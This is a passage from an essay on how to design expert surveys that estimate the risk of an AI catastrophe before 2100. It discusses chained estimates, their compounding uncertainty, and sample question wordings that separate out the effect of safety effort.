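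Errors accumulate along such a chain. Suppose three surveys in a row each find that two years of additional effort multiplied the odds of catastrophe by 0.9. Together they multiply the odds by 0.73, a reduction of about a quarter. If each 0.9 could be anything from 0.81 to 0.99, the combined figure could be anything from 0.53 to 0.97, which is a reduction of between 47% and 3%. Each survey would also reflect what people believed that year, so the chain would mix several views of how hard the problem is. Even with these problems, the chain is better than a single guess about a world nobody can picture.

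The chain can't cover estimates made before the first survey that included such a question. For estimates from 2008 to 2014, the range from step 4 is probably the best comparison we will get.

### Questions for future surveys

Adding a few sentences to surveys could avoid most of these difficulties. Every version below should name the same event and end date, written here as "an AI catastrophe before 2100", and define what counts as a catastrophe.

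- All-things-considered: "What is the probability of an AI catastrophe before 2100? Include everything you expect governments, companies and researchers to do about the risk, even if they have not started."
- Frozen effort: "Suppose that the staff, money and laws devoted to AI safety stay at the levels on the attached sheet until 2100, however much the AI industry grows. Suppose that the reason has nothing to do with how dangerous AI is. Researchers keep working, their results accumulate, and they can use any AI tools available at the time. What is the probability of an AI catastrophe before 2100?"
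- Fixed year: the same question and the same sheet in every later survey, with the levels of 2026.
- Expected effort: "How many people do you expect to be working full-time on AI safety in 2035? Give a low, a middle and a high figure."
- Catastrophe before a measure: "What is the probability that an AI catastrophe happens before 2100 and before any binding international limit on AI development takes effect?"

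The sheet could be half a page long. For 2026 it might list McAleese's count of about 1,100 full-time equivalents, the largest funders' budgets, the British and American institutes, and the main duties under the European and Californian laws. Respondents need the sheet because many researchers seem to know little about the field. Before showing it to them, the organisers should ask how large they think the field is, since an all-things-considered estimate depends on what the person believed when she gave it. They should also collect that estimate before showing the sheet, or collect it from a separate group, so that the new information doesn't change it.

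The frozen-effort question holds spending constant in absolute terms, not as a share of the industry, and lets researchers use better tools. An organiser could reasonably choose differently on either point and change the wording, as long as the next survey keeps the change.

The organisers could assign each person one version of the question at random, so that nobody feels obliged to make the frozen-effort number higher. They could no longer compare one person's two answers, but with many hundreds of respondents, the difference between the medians would show how much the group as a whole expects future effort to help. Unlike a randomised drug trial, the survey couldn't measure the actual effect of safety work. It would at least replace the two guesses behind the converted 2008 figures with the views of a whole sample.

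A survey that can add only one question should use the fixed-year version. Its organisers could repeat the question word for word in 2030, and any difference in the answers couldn't come from a change in the assumed level of safety effort.
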